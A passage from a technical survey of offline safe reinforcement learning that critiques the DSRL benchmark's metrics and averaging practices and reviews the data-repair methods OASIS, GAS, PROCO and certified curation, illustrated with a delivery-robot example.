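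They then merged the trajectories and deleted many of those with similar total reward and total cost. The same procedure would remove most of the delivery robot's 800 trips on route A, because they all have the same reward and cost. An unmodified DSRL dataset is therefore varied and much more even than most real records, so a learner tested on it faces little of the skew that makes those records hard to use.

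The datasets still contain plenty of unsafe behaviour. In *Certified Safety Curation*, which uses 20 of the tasks, Haroon and Fleming (2026) report that 9% to 52% of the trajectories in each dataset are safe at the limits they chose.

### Filters that make the data worse

DSRL includes filters that reintroduce defects into the data. One thins the data, another deletes trajectories within a chosen range of reward and cost, and a third adds outliers by relabelling some high-cost trajectories with a low cost and a high reward. The outlier filter imitates a lucky recording, like the delivery robot's one trip on an empty route A. All the filters are deterministic, so research groups that use the same settings get the same dataset.

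Liu and colleagues used the deletion filter to make two kinds of dataset. They made "tempting" datasets by removing the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the range, so the high-reward trajectories that remained mostly had high cost. They made "low-reward" datasets by removing the high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half. The tempting data usually led to policies with high reward and high cost on the BulletSafetyGym tasks, while the low-reward data tended to make policies safer. This agrees with the earlier experiment on ε-reducibility, in which deleting rewarding but unsafe trajectories lowered the cost of policies from algorithms that ignored cost.

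Most algorithms incurred more cost when trained on less data. BCQ-Lag, which combines a standard offline algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and the conservative method CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT was robust. When up to 10% of the data were outliers, CPQ lost much of its reward and incurred more cost on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. These results are averages over groups of tasks, so they don't show which tasks caused the change.

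The most useful filter for zero-shot control would delete trajectories whose costs fall within a band, so that researchers could test a cost limit that no recorded trajectory comes near. Liu and colleagues mention using the deletion filter this way, but their experiments cover only the tempting and low-reward datasets.

### Four criteria and two formulas

Liu and colleagues list four criteria for judging an algorithm, in order of importance. First, it should satisfy the safety constraint. Second, it should collect as much reward as possible within that constraint. Third, it should generalise, which for them means learning from suboptimal data and handling conditions and requirements absent from training. Fourth, it should be robust to outliers in the data. They state that the benchmark focuses on safety and reward and addresses the other two criteria mainly through the filters.

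Rewards and costs have different scales in different tasks, so DSRL normalises both:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε)

Here R and C are the policy's average total reward and cost, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. Filtering the dataset does not change r_min or r_max. When κ is 0, ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Otherwise ε is 0, and the normalised cost is C/κ. The 2023 version of the reward formula multiplies by 100, which is why some papers report a reward of 54 and others 0.54.

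The benchmark counts a policy as unsafe if its normalised cost is above 1, and compares rewards only among safe policies. The scores below are for the delivery robot at κ = 15, with r_min = 4 and r_max = 10.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A on one trip in six, otherwise B | 7.5 | 15 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
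| Always B | 7 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always C | 4 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The best policy for this limit has a cost of exactly 1.00. Haroon and Fleming would count it as safe, as the definition of a CMDP requires. Liu and colleagues count a policy as safe only if its cost is below 1, so strictly speaking they would reject it.

Normalised reward is measured against r_max, which comes from the best trajectory at any cost, not the best one within the limit. That trajectory is often unsafe. For the robot, the best possible policy at κ = 5 earns 4.9, a normalised reward of 0.15, while the best possible policy scores 0.58 at κ = 15 and 1.00 at κ = 30. A normalised reward of 0.15 may therefore be poor or optimal, depending on the limit, and only a comparison with other safe policies at that limit can show which.

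A method can also pass or fail by a margin smaller than the noise in its scores. On a circling task called PointCircle2, a clone of the safe trajectories had a normalised cost of 0.99 (standard deviation 0.35) and CDT had 1.05 (standard deviation 0.08), so the clone passes and CDT fails. Over all 38 tasks, the clone passes on 31 and CDT on 21, although Liu and colleagues write that CDT generally earns more reward while staying safe.

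### Averaging over limits

Earlier studies tested agents at one cost limit. Liu and colleagues instead use three limits per task, three training runs with different random seeds, and 20 test episodes for each combination, then average the results of all 180 episodes. They liken this average to the area under a curve, a standard score for a classifier across all its possible thresholds.

Of the algorithms tested, only CDT takes the cost limit as an input. The others need retraining for each limit. A good average across limits can therefore come from three separate policies that each work at one limit, so it is evidence of zero-shot adaptation only if the method used a single policy throughout.

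Averaging can also let a policy pass when it violates a limit. Suppose a policy has costs of 14, 16 and 24 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its normalised costs are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.93, so it passes although it exceeds the strictest limit by 40%.

A policy can even pass while ignoring the limit altogether. If its cost is always c, its score over the limits 10, 20 and 40 is

c × (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40) / 3 = c / 17.1

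so any constant cost up to 17 passes. With the SafetyGymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80, any constant cost up to 34 does. This happens in the published results. Liu and colleagues include a clone of the whole dataset, which does not take the limit into account, and it passes on seven of the 38 tasks. On three of them (PointGoal1, PointPush2 and CarPush2), its scores of 0.90 to 0.95 correspond to costs of 31 to 33 per episode, well above the strictest limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming trained the same kind of clone for PointGoal1 and measured a cost of 36.9. They used a single limit of 25, so in their results it fails.

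Averages over tasks have the same weakness. The main text of the 2023 paper reports three of the nine MetaDrive tasks, on which the policy cloned from safe trajectories has an average cost of 1.20. In the same experiments, its average over all nine tasks is 0.58. The difference is mostly due to one task with a cost of 3.25, which raises an average of three tasks more than an average of nine.

Averaging over random seeds can also hide unsafe policies. On PointCircle1, Haroon and Fleming used their own method to train five policies that differed only in random seed, and tested each for 2,000 episodes. Two had costs of 59.1 and 27.6 against a limit of 25, and the other three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3. The average is 21, which counts as safe, but an operator who deployed one of the five at random would have a two in five chance of picking an unsafe one. The properties of the training data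 that Haroon and Fleming examined, such as its size and its share of unsafe trajectories, were too weakly related to cost to identify the unsafe policies before running them.

### How many episodes exceed the limit

Average cost is a poor guide to individual episodes, even for one policy at one limit. The delivery robot's best policy at κ = 15 scores exactly 1.00, although one trip in six has a cost of twice the limit.

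Haroon and Fleming measured how common such episodes are on 15 of the DSRL tasks by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and counting those whose cost exceeded the limit. From the counts they calculated a 90% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation, which is the highest probability that remains plausible given the data. They did this for policies cloned from three datasets: all trajectories, only the safe ones according to the true cost labels, and a selection made by their own method, which learns from comparisons between short clips and from a small number of labels.

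| Training data | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Upper limit on share of episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 2 of 15 | 62.7% |
| Safe trajectories, true labels | 12 of 15 | 24.3% |
| Haroon and Fleming's selection | 12 of 15 | 22.4% |

These figures pool all 15 tasks. For the policies cloned from selected data, they are based on 7,500 episodes, so the observed shares are less than one percentage point below the figures. About a quarter of the episodes therefore exceeded the cost limit, even though every trajectory in the fully labelled training set stayed within it.

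The average cost is a poor guide to the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit. On PointGoal1, the policy cloned from safe trajectories had an average cost of 12.6, half the limit, but its violation rate could be as high as 22%. On PointGoal2, the average was 85% of the limit and the violation rate was up to 35%. Conversely, on a task with a swimming robot, the same method failed with an average cost of 37 against a limit of 20, although at most 49% of its episodes were over the limit, because a minority of very bad episodes raised the average.

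A violation rate ignores how far an episode exceeds the cost limit, so with a limit of 25, a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 260. Estimating the rate precisely also takes many episodes. If a policy has no violations in 20 episodes, the number DSRL uses per seed and cost limit, the 90% upper confidence bound on its violation probability is still 11%. The bound falls to 2.3% after 100 episodes without a violation and 0.5% after 500. Collecting these episodes requires running the policy, which the offline setting may be meant to avoid.

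### The same baseline in different papers

Many papers compare their methods with CDT, so comparing its scores across papers gives an idea of how much results depend on the protocol. DSRL averages the normalised cost over limits of 20, 40 and 80 on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. Haroon and Fleming trained CDT themselves and tested it at a single limit per task, with three seeds and 100 episodes. The table covers the eight tasks in which a robot reaches goals or presses buttons. Its last column converts Haroon and Fleming's raw costs to the DSRL average, assuming the cost does not change with the limit.

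| Task | DSRL, three limits | Haroon and Fleming, limit 25 | Haroon and Fleming, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 1.07 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.21 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.34 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.25 | 2.61 | 1.91 |
| PointButton1 | 1.68 | 4.66 | 3.40 |
| PointButton2 | 1.57 | 3.70 | 2.70 |
| CarButton1 | 1.60 | 4.19 | 3.05 |
| CarButton2 | 1.58 | 3.91 | 2.85 |

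On the two easier goal tasks, the papers' scores differ almost entirely because they use different limits, and the converted scores are close to DSRL's. On the button tasks, the converted cost is still 1.7 to 2 times DSRL's. The conversion is reasonable for these tasks because Haroon and Fleming found that CDT's cost hardly changed when they requested costs from 5 to 25. If it does rise at 40 and 80, the real gap is larger. The rest of the gap on the button tasks must come from differences in training or implementation, or from chance.

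The papers agree better on the other seven tasks they share. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the cost is 0.01 in DSRL, 0.27 in Haroon and Fleming, and 0.04 in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, all far below 1. Haroon and Fleming agree with DSRL on whether the cost is below 1 for 14 of the 15 tasks. The exception is the swimming robot, at 0.96 in DSRL and 1.16 in their tests. Whether a baseline is judged safe thus seems fairly reproducible, but the size of its violation is much less so. A claim that a new method halves CDT's cost could reflect only which version of CDT the developers ran.

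Results also vary within a single paper. Haroon and Fleming report two evaluations of CDT at the limit of 25, each with three seeds. The costs were 6.1 and 13.2 on PointCircle1, and 116.5 and 101.2 on PointButton1.

Rewards are harder to compare because Haroon and Fleming report them in raw units, and converting these units requires the constants r_min and r_max for each task.

### Protocols

The number of tasks, limits and episodes differs considerably between studies.

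| | DSRL | Haroon and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 38 | 15, plus 5 to test transfer |
| Limits per task | 3 | 1 |
| Limits | 10 to 80 | 20 or 25, and 10 on the transfer tasks |
| Seeds | 3 | 5 for their own method, 3 for CDT |
| Episodes per seed and limit | 20 | 100, with 2,000 in a later check |

Haroon and Fleming take their tasks and limits from the earlier papers they compare against. This leaves out all the MetaDrive tasks, the object-pushing tasks and two car-circling tasks. The omissions make CDT look less safe, since by DSRL's figures it is safe on 6 of the 15 main tasks (40%) but on 21 of all 38 (55%).

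The O3SRL paper, on another offline method, uses a single cost limit of 5. This is demanding because datasets usually contain few trajectories with such a low cost. It is also sensitive to small differences, since one more violation per episode raises the normalised cost by 0.2, compared with 0.0125 at a limit of 80. A result at one limit does not show whether a method would make use of a looser one. A very cautious policy could do well at 5 but miss most of the available reward at 40.

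More test episodes may matter less than more seeds. Haroon and Fleming increased the number of test episodes from 100 to 2,000 for each policy trained with their own method, and none of the 15 verdicts changed. But on PointCircle1, policies that differed only in their seed had costs of 5 and 59.

### Curves, areas and tails

The simplest alternative to a single score is to plot reward against cost for every limit. Haroon and Fleming do this for CDT on nine tasks. On the four goal tasks, every point lies above the limit, even when they requested a cost as low as a fifth of it. A single normalised cost of 1.47 would not show whether requesting a lower cost would help. The plot also shows whether the achieved cost follows the requested one.

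Curves are hard to rank, so it is tempting to reduce them to an area. For the delivery robot, the highest achievable reward rises from 4 at κ = 2 to 7 at κ = 12 and 10 at κ = 30. The area under this curve is

10 × 5.5 + 18 × 8.5 = 208

One could then score any policy by the area under its reward curve, counting the reward as zero wherever the policy breaks the limit. A robot that always takes route C earns 4 at every limit from 2 to 30, for an area of 112. A robot with the fixed mixture for κ = 15 earns 7.5 at limits of 15 and above and scores zero below that, for an area of 112.5. Both score 54% of the maximum, although the first robot is safe at every limit and the second is unsafe at nearly half of them. The area therefore needs to be reported with a count of the limits that the policy violates.

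Tail risk measures how severe the bad episodes are. It is commonly scored with conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. Suppose one robot incurs a cost of 30 on one trip in six and 12 otherwise, and another incurs 75 on one trip in six and 3 otherwise. Both have an average cost of 15 and a violation rate of 17% at κ = 15, but their average costs over the worst tenth of trips are 30 and 75. However, conditional value at risk uses only a small part of the test data, such as two episodes out of 20 when averaging over the worst tenth.

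Haroon and Fleming also calculated an upper confidence bound on the average cost itself, using 2,000 episodes per policy and assuming only that the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1,000. The policies trained with their method had an average cost within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks. On 10 of those tasks, the upper confidence bound was also below the cost limit for every seed. On the other two, at least one seed did not meet this stricter test.

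### Choosing settings by online testing

Every method has settings to choose, such as network size or penalty strength. Someone with only recorded data has to choose them without trying the resulting policies, but Liu and colleagues chose them by running policies in the simulator. They first tuned each algorithm without a cost limit, then searched for the best safety settings at a limit of 40, and finally tuned the settings specific to each algorithm, such as the number of attention heads in CDT. They explain that they wanted to measure what each algorithm is capable of, and that tuning without interaction remains an open research problem.

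The DSRL scores are therefore closer to an upper estimate of what an operator would get from the same algorithms. The cost limit used for tuning may also affect the scores, because settings that work well at 40, the loosest of the three limits in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, may be too permissive at 10.

Online testing can also make an unsafe method look safe by chance. Suppose ten versions of a policy all have a true average cost of 16 at a limit of 15, and the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. In a test of 20 episodes, each version has about a 33% chance of an average below 15. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 98%. A developer who reports the best version, with its score from the same test, will almost always report a policy that appears safe. Liu and colleagues avoid one form of this problem by reporting the final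 version of each policy rather than the best one seen during training.

The cost that the operator requests from CDT is another such setting. When the requested cost equaled the actual limit, Haroon and Fleming's CDT was safe on 5 of their 15 tasks. When they used the best request for each task, going as low as a fifth of the limit, it was safe on 7. On the five transfer tasks from BulletSafetyGym, with a limit of 10, CDT was safe on one task when asked for a cost of 10 and on all five when asked for 2. An operator could not know which request works without trying it.

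### Conditions that stay the same

DSRL tests a policy in the same simulator that produced its data. Starting positions and traffic vary, but the robot's body and the way the environment responds to its actions stay the same. A policy can meet its cost limit there and still fail in conditions that the data does not cover, such as worn brakes on a delivery robot or, for an insulin controller, a patient unlike those in its records. Liu and colleagues, who created DSRL, suggest that future metrics should account for changes in the environment.

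Each DSRL task also records only one cost and uses it both to train and to score the policy, so the benchmark cannot test whether a policy could obey a new rule, such as keeping away from the school.

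## Repairing the dataset before or during training

If the best policy for a given limit hardly appears in the dataset, one option is to change the data instead of the learning algorithm. Researchers have generated new trajectories, reweighted or relabelled old ones, added artificial violations and removed trajectories.

### Why staying close to the records backfires

Offline learners usually avoid out-of-distribution actions by adding a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy β:

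maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − κ) − w × D(π, β)

Here D measures how much the two policies differ, and w is a fixed weight. The penalty makes sense if β was good. But copying the delivery robot's 1,000 trips gives an average cost of 26.2, because 800 of them took route A. Suppose the penalty in effect limits the robot to changing its route on 20% of trips. Even if it moves all of those from A to C, its average cost only falls to 20.6, so it cannot meet a limit of 15 however large λ gets.

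The penalty also hurts performance when the records are too cautious. If 800 trips had used route C and 20 had used route A, the same restriction would hold the robot's reward to 5.86 under a limit of 30, while always taking A would earn 10. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call this the safe dataset mismatch in *OASIS*. They call a dataset tempting if the policy that produced it earns more reward than the best safe policy, and conservative if it has both a lower reward and a lower cost than the best safe policy.

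Their theory bounds the gap in discounted cost between the learned policy and the best safe one by

2 C_max / (1 − γ) × (difference in states visited + difference in actions chosen)

where C_max is the highest cost of a single step and both differences lie between 0 and 1. The first compares the dataset with the best safe policy, and the second compares the learned policy with it. With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 200. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is empty once the two differences add up to 0.5. It supports the direction of the argument but not its size.

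The simplest repair is to sample good trajectories more often. If the robot's learner drew each trip on route C 40 times as often as each trip on A, the two routes would appear equally often in training. Yao and colleagues found that such reweighting worked when the dataset covered the full range of rewards and costs. It did not work well on a tempting dataset, because reweighting cannot add trips that nobody recorded.

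### OASIS: generating safer data for one limit

OASIS therefore generates trajectories with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. The model trains on the state sequences from short stretches of recorded trajectories, each labeled with its total reward and total cost. The labels are hidden in a quarter of the training examples, so the model learns to remove noise both with and without them. Three smaller models learn from the same records to predict the reward, the cost, and the action that leads from one state to the next.

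To generate data, the algorithm picks a recorded state as a starting point and fills the rest of the stretch with noise. It then removes the noise step by step while holding the first state fixed. At each step it combines the network's two noise estimates:

estimate = estimate without labels + guidance weight × (estimate with labels − estimate without labels)

The requested cost comes from the limit κ, and the developers choose the requested reward by looking at the data. The smaller models then fill in the actions, rewards and costs. BCQ-Lag, the offline algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, trains on the resulting data.

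Yao and colleagues tested this on six BulletSafetyGym tasks in which a simulated ball, car or drone runs or circles. They left few safe demonstrations in the datasets to make them tempting, and set the cost limit to 20. One comparison kept BCQ-Lag but replaced the diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator. Another was FISOR, a diffusion policy designed to allow no violations. The figures are averages over the six tasks, with cost as a multiple of the limit and reward as a share of the highest recorded reward.

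| Method | Training data | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | Original | 0.78 | 3.21 | 0 of 6 |
| BCQ-Lag | Generated by the autoencoder | 0.41 | 1.78 | 1 of 6 |
| BCQ-Lag | Generated by OASIS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | Original | 0.63 | 2.44 | 1 of 6 |
| FISOR | Original | 0.41 | 0.48 | 5 of 6 |

The first three rows use the same learner, so the improvement comes from the data. The autoencoder helped much less because it produced nearly the same trajectories whatever reward and cost the researchers requested. On one task, OASIS still produced a good policy when the generated data was less than 2% of the size of the original dataset.

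The safety margins are less solid than the six-out-of-six result suggests. Each result averages three seeds, and on the car-circling task the cost was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59. On the drone-running task the policy was safe but earned a reward of only 0.13. When Yao and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 40 noise-removal steps on two tasks, the reward hardly changed, but the cost ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on one task and from 0 to 0.79 on the other. They nevertheless concluded that performance hardly changes.

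OASIS trains a policy for one cost limit at a time. Its generator takes the requested cost as an input, so an operator could reuse it for a new limit but would have to generate a new dataset and retrain BCQ-Lag.

The generated data contains no new facts about the environment, since it all comes from models fitted to the original records. It can still be more useful than the originals. If routes B and C cross at a junction, the generator may produce a trip that starts on B and finishes on C, which no robot ever made. A learner that values actions by bootstrapping could in principle find the same combination itself, but one that must stay close to β might not be allowed to use it.

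Generated data can also misrepresent the environment. A generator conditioned on high reward and low cost would tend to reproduce the 20 lucky trips on which route A was empty, so the learner would train on data in which route A is usually empty.

The safety guarantee for OASIS does not rule this out because it assumes most of what it would need to prove, namely that for some requested reward and cost, the generated states closely match those the best safe policy would visit.

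### GAS: reshaping the data for many limits

*GAS* (Goal-Assisted Stitching) keeps the recorded steps and changes how the learner samples and labels them. Stitching means combining good parts of different trajectories. The method targets a weakness of CDT, in which the operator specifies a reward and a cost at deployment. The operator can easily request an impossible pair, such as a reward of 10 at a cost of 5 from the delivery robot, and CDT does not prioritize the cost when the two conflict.

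The first change adds labels to the data. CDT labels each step with the reward and cost from that step to the end of the episode. GAS adds a label for every possible earlier end point, so an episode of 200 steps yields 20,100 labelled segments instead of 200. GAS then treats a good stretch of 50 steps from the middle of an episode as evidence of what is possible with 50 steps left.

GAS then varies the targets attached to each segment. It draws the target reward from within 10% of the segment's actual reward, and the target cost from between the segment's actual cost and the highest cost in the data. A segment with a cost of 5 becomes an example of acceptable behaviour for a limit of 5, 20 or 80, so one training run can cover many limits.

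To offset the large number of steps with low cost and low reward, the reshaping selects the steps whose reward ranks in the top 10% at each level of cost. Half of the training samples come from this selection and half from the full dataset, so each selected step appears 11 times as often as each unselected step, and the selected tenth makes up 55% of the samples. Taken literally, the rule selects the same share of steps at every cost, so it evens out rewards but leaves rare cost levels as rare as before.

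Two networks, called goal functions, replace the operator's guess. Given a state, the targets and the time left, one estimates the highest reward reachable within the cost target, based on the data, and the other estimates the cost that goes with it. Both learn by expectile regression, which resembles ordinary averaging but penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The weight α sets the imbalance. GAS uses 0.8, so an underestimate counts four times as much as an overestimate of the same size.

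If nine trips from a state earned 4 and one lucky trip earned 10, the average is 4.6, while the expectile is 5.8 at α = 0.8 and 9.5 at α = 0.99. A high α therefore sets goals that can be reached only by luck. In the experiments, GAS with α = 0.99 exceeded the limit on a drone-running task, while α = 0.5, the plain average, performed much like CDT.

The policy takes the targets and both estimated goals as inputs and learns to reproduce recorded actions. Training gives more weight to actions from segments that beat the estimated reward goal, and no weight to cases where the estimated cost goal exceeds the target.

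The tests cover eight BulletSafetyGym and four SafetyGymnasium tasks, with five seeds and ten episodes per limit. Tight limits were 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest recorded cost, and loose limits were 70%, 80% and 90%. Averaged over the three tight limits, GAS stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks and CDT on 4. On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, GAS and CDT earned almost the same average reward (0.66 and 0.67), but GAS's cost was 0.67 times the limit and CDT's was 1.12 times. Under loose limits both were safe on average, and GAS earned a reward of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for CDT.

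In a separate test, *GAS* reports that one trained GAS policy kept its costs below all nine limits tested, from 10% to 90%, while CDT exceeded some of them, mainly those below 30%. On one task, GAS took 8 hours 20 minutes to train and the conservative method CPQ took 2 hours 19 minutes. CPQ has to train again for each limit, so GAS takes less total training time for four or more limits.

GAS still relies partly on the operator's guess. The researchers chose a target reward by hand for every task and every limit, such as 420 for the rolling ball at the strictest limit and 1,200 at the loosest. They show that, at one limit, the exact value matters little if training varied the targets. Without that variation, GAS was safe only within a narrow range of requested rewards.

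Most of the gain from GAS seems to come from the goal functions and the extra segments, and the reshaping may not be what makes it safe. The only test of the reshaping covers one task. In that test, the share of samples drawn from the selected steps mainly affected how fast the policy learned early in training, not its final performance, though performance did suffer when the selection included nearly all the data.

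*GAS* acknowledges that its method selects good segments from safe data and does not construct new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe records.

### PROCO: adding the missing violations

Neither repair helps much when the records contain no violations. In that case, PROCO, the method by Xue and colleagues, relies on a one- or two-sentence description of the constraint. Because the policy should never violate the constraint, PROCO must also recognise safe-but-infeasible states, where no violation has occurred yet but one is unavoidable.

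A large language model receives the description, an explanation of what each number in the state means, and an instruction to be somewhat more cautious than the rule. It returns a short program that labels a state as safe or unsafe. An automatic check then runs the program on the records. The program must flag all of up to 100 unsafe transitions, if any are available, and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If the program fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

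In one task, a robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch pillars. The first program flagged states within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which covered 2% of the safe data. The second extended the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

PROCO trains seven models of the environment on the safe records and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. Starting from recorded states, it adds random noise to the current policy's action and predicts the next state. If the program flags any of the five models' predictions, PROCO stores the step as an artificial violation; otherwise it discards the step. The feasibility equation then propagates the violation back to the states that lead to it. The artificial steps train only the estimates of danger, while the reward estimates and the policy still learn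 from the original records.

The predictions extend only one step ahead because errors accumulate over longer sequences. The written cost function therefore has to be cautious. A robot sliding towards a pillar may be several steps from contact but only one step from a boundary drawn 0.6 metres around it.

Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks, except for 100 transitions per task for checking the program. They added PROCO to the existing methods FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. CAPS chooses among several candidate actions at deployment, and LSPC looks for high-reward actions among those that a generative model identifies as safe. Although the aim is zero violations, they counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode.

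| Base method | Reward | Reward with PROCO | Cost per episode | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 107 | 6 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 50 | 7 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 70 | 14 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

The large fall in cost came with a large loss of reward. FISOR and PROCO together earned a reward of 0.03 or less on six of the 17 tasks, where 0 is the reward of the worst recorded trajectory. On five of those tasks the robot was safe but achieved very little, and on the sixth its average cost of 11.5 was also above the cut-off of 10. Xue and colleagues also restored the unsafe data in steps. PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone while unsafe data was scarce, but once all of it was restored, adding PROCO lowered reward in exchange for extra safety.

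#### When the program or the model is wrong

Errors in the program make the resulting policy less safe. When Xue and colleagues allowed no rounds of correction, the average cost of FISOR with PROCO rose from 6 to 14.5, and the number of tasks on which it was safe fell from 15 to 8. The choice of language model also mattered, and DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

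The check on 100 unsafe transitions catches some errors that are not obvious from the description. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the state contains the speed at the end of each step, but a violation depends on the speed during the step. A program with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 violations, and a program with a 10% margin missed one. The language model then widened the margin to 15%.

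But the check is weak evidence about violations of other kinds. Even if a program flags all 100 transitions and these are a fair sample, it could still miss up to 2.3% of violations (at 90% confidence). The sample is also no longer independent once the language model has used it to revise the program. If there are no unsafe transitions, the check can only measure how cautious the program is, not whether it is right.

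Errors in the environment models can make the policy too cautious, if the models predict collisions that would not happen, or make some infeasible states look safe, if they miss collisions. Xue and colleagues compared PROCO with a version of FISOR trained on plenty of unsafe data, and found almost no states that only PROCO classified as safe. Longer predictions made policies less safe on the navigation tasks, where the environment is harder to model, but made little difference on the speed-limit tasks.

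They also prove that, whatever the model error, adding PROCO does not lower the estimated danger of a recorded state unless the estimate stays above the threshold for infeasibility. They conclude that PROCO will not make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. The theorem covers the estimates, not the trained policy's behaviour, and the measured cost rose in three of the 51 combinations of method and task. On the walking task, adding PROCO raised violations per episode from 0 to about 21 for LSPC and from 4 to 28 for CAPS.

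PROCO adds information from outside the dataset through the description and the language model's knowledge of what the sensor readings mean. The learner uses these to identify which states are bad. The models still learn from the dataset how the world responds to an action, and they have to extrapolate where the data stop.

The method handles a single constraint with a limit of zero. If the rule changes, an operator can write a new description and reuse the environment models, which take 0.58 hours to train in Xue and colleagues' example. Producing the new program, the artificial violations and the policy then takes up to 2.1 hours more. An operator could add a rule about keeping away from a school this way if the state includes the robot's position, but it would require retraining.

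### Certified curation: filtering with a guarantee

Haroon and Fleming's method discards trajectories that look unsafe and trains a policy to copy the rest, without generating new data. It suits cases where nobody can write down a cost function but a person can judge which of two short clips looks safer and, sometimes, whether a whole episode exceeded its limit.

The comparisons train a function V that gives each state a safety score. The model assumes that the probability of a person calling clip 1 safer than clip 2 is

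1 / (1 + exp(−(sum of V over clip 1 − sum of V over clip 2)))

A trajectory's score is the average of V over its states. Such comparisons determine only sums over clips, so the scores of single states are unreliable, but averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of the error.

#### How the certificate works

Finally, the algorithm decides how many of the top-scoring trajectories to keep. A person labels 200 randomly drawn trajectories from the dataset as within or over the limit. The algorithm first considers the top 15% by score and tests whether more than a quarter of them could be unsafe. If the test rules this out at the 10% significance level, the algorithm moves to a slightly larger selection, and so on up to the top 70%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed.

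Of the robot's 1,000 trips at a limit of 15, the top 15% are 150 trips, and about 30 of them will be among the 200 labelled ones. If 38 of the 150 were unsafe, just over a quarter, the chance of finding at most 4 unsafe trips among the 30 would be 7%, and the chance of at most 5 would be 16%. The selection therefore passes if at most 4 of the 30 are unsafe.

Since 200 of the 1,000 trips are safe at this limit, a good score could fill the top 150 with safe trips, and the selection could be certified. At a limit of 5, only 20 trips are safe, so at least 130 of the top 150 are unsafe whatever the score. The test should then fail, and the algorithm returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. A new limit therefore requires a new policy and either new labels or recorded costs for the labelled trips. The clip comparisons can be reused, because which clip is safer does not depend on the limit.

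Formally, the guarantee is

P(the algorithm issues a certificate and more than 25% of the selection is unsafe) ≤ 10%

where the probability is over the random choice of trajectories to label. It makes no assumption about how good the safety score is. It is also not the probability that a given certificate is wrong. If the algorithm issued a certificate in 12% of runs and was wrong in 9% of runs, it would satisfy the guarantee although three in four of its certificates were false. Each run has its own 10%, so an operator who certifies selections for three different limits could face up to a 30% chance of at least one false certificate.

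#### Why the certificate does not bound the policy's cost

The certificate applies to the training set. A quarter of the selected trajectories may still be unsafe, and the labels record only whether an episode exceeded the limit, not by how much. If three quarters of the selected episodes have a cost of 2, the average cost is 9.25 when the rest have a cost of 31 and 51.5 when they have a cost of 200, but the certificate is the same in both cases.

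Copying adds further error because a cloned policy makes small mistakes, drifts into states that the selected trajectories do not contain, and then has no good example to follow. In the episode-level tests, even policies cloned only from safe trajectories exceeded the limit in roughly a quarter of episodes. Haroon and Fleming therefore report the policies' measured costs and do not claim a bound.

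The algorithm also certified its selections on only four of the 15 DSRL tasks, two with walking or running robots and two with goal-reaching ones. The policies were well within the limit on all four, with costs of at most 3 against a limit of 20 and at most 9 against a limit of 25. The other eight safe results came from uncertified selections, so they support the filter but not the guarantee. On the swimming task, where the selection was uncertified, the average cost was 59 against a limit of 20.

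On certified selections, the algorithm also drops the lower-reward half of the trajectories before cloning. This would be risky on an uncertified selection, because high-reward trajectories there also tend to have high cost.

Haroon and Fleming found that weighting individual steps did not work as well as selecting whole trajectories, even when they replaced V with the exact cost. With exact values, the running and four-legged robots incurred costs of up to 235 and 169, respectively, against a limit of 20. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, which weighting single steps breaks up. GAS also weights single steps and stays within most limits, but its policy is given the remaining cost budget, and its weights reflect the outcome of a whole segment.

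The clip comparisons made little difference to the number of tasks with safe policies. A classifier trained only on the 200 labelled trajectories gave safe policies on 11 tasks, compared with 12 for the full method. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the answers in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method works when the people answering make mistakes or disagree.

Filtering adds no behaviour to the dataset, but the labels add information about which existing behaviour is safe. That can be enough to help other learners. For example, training CDT on a certified selection of the data made it safe, which requesting a lower cost had not done.

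## Sequence models and diffusion planners that take the cost limit as an input

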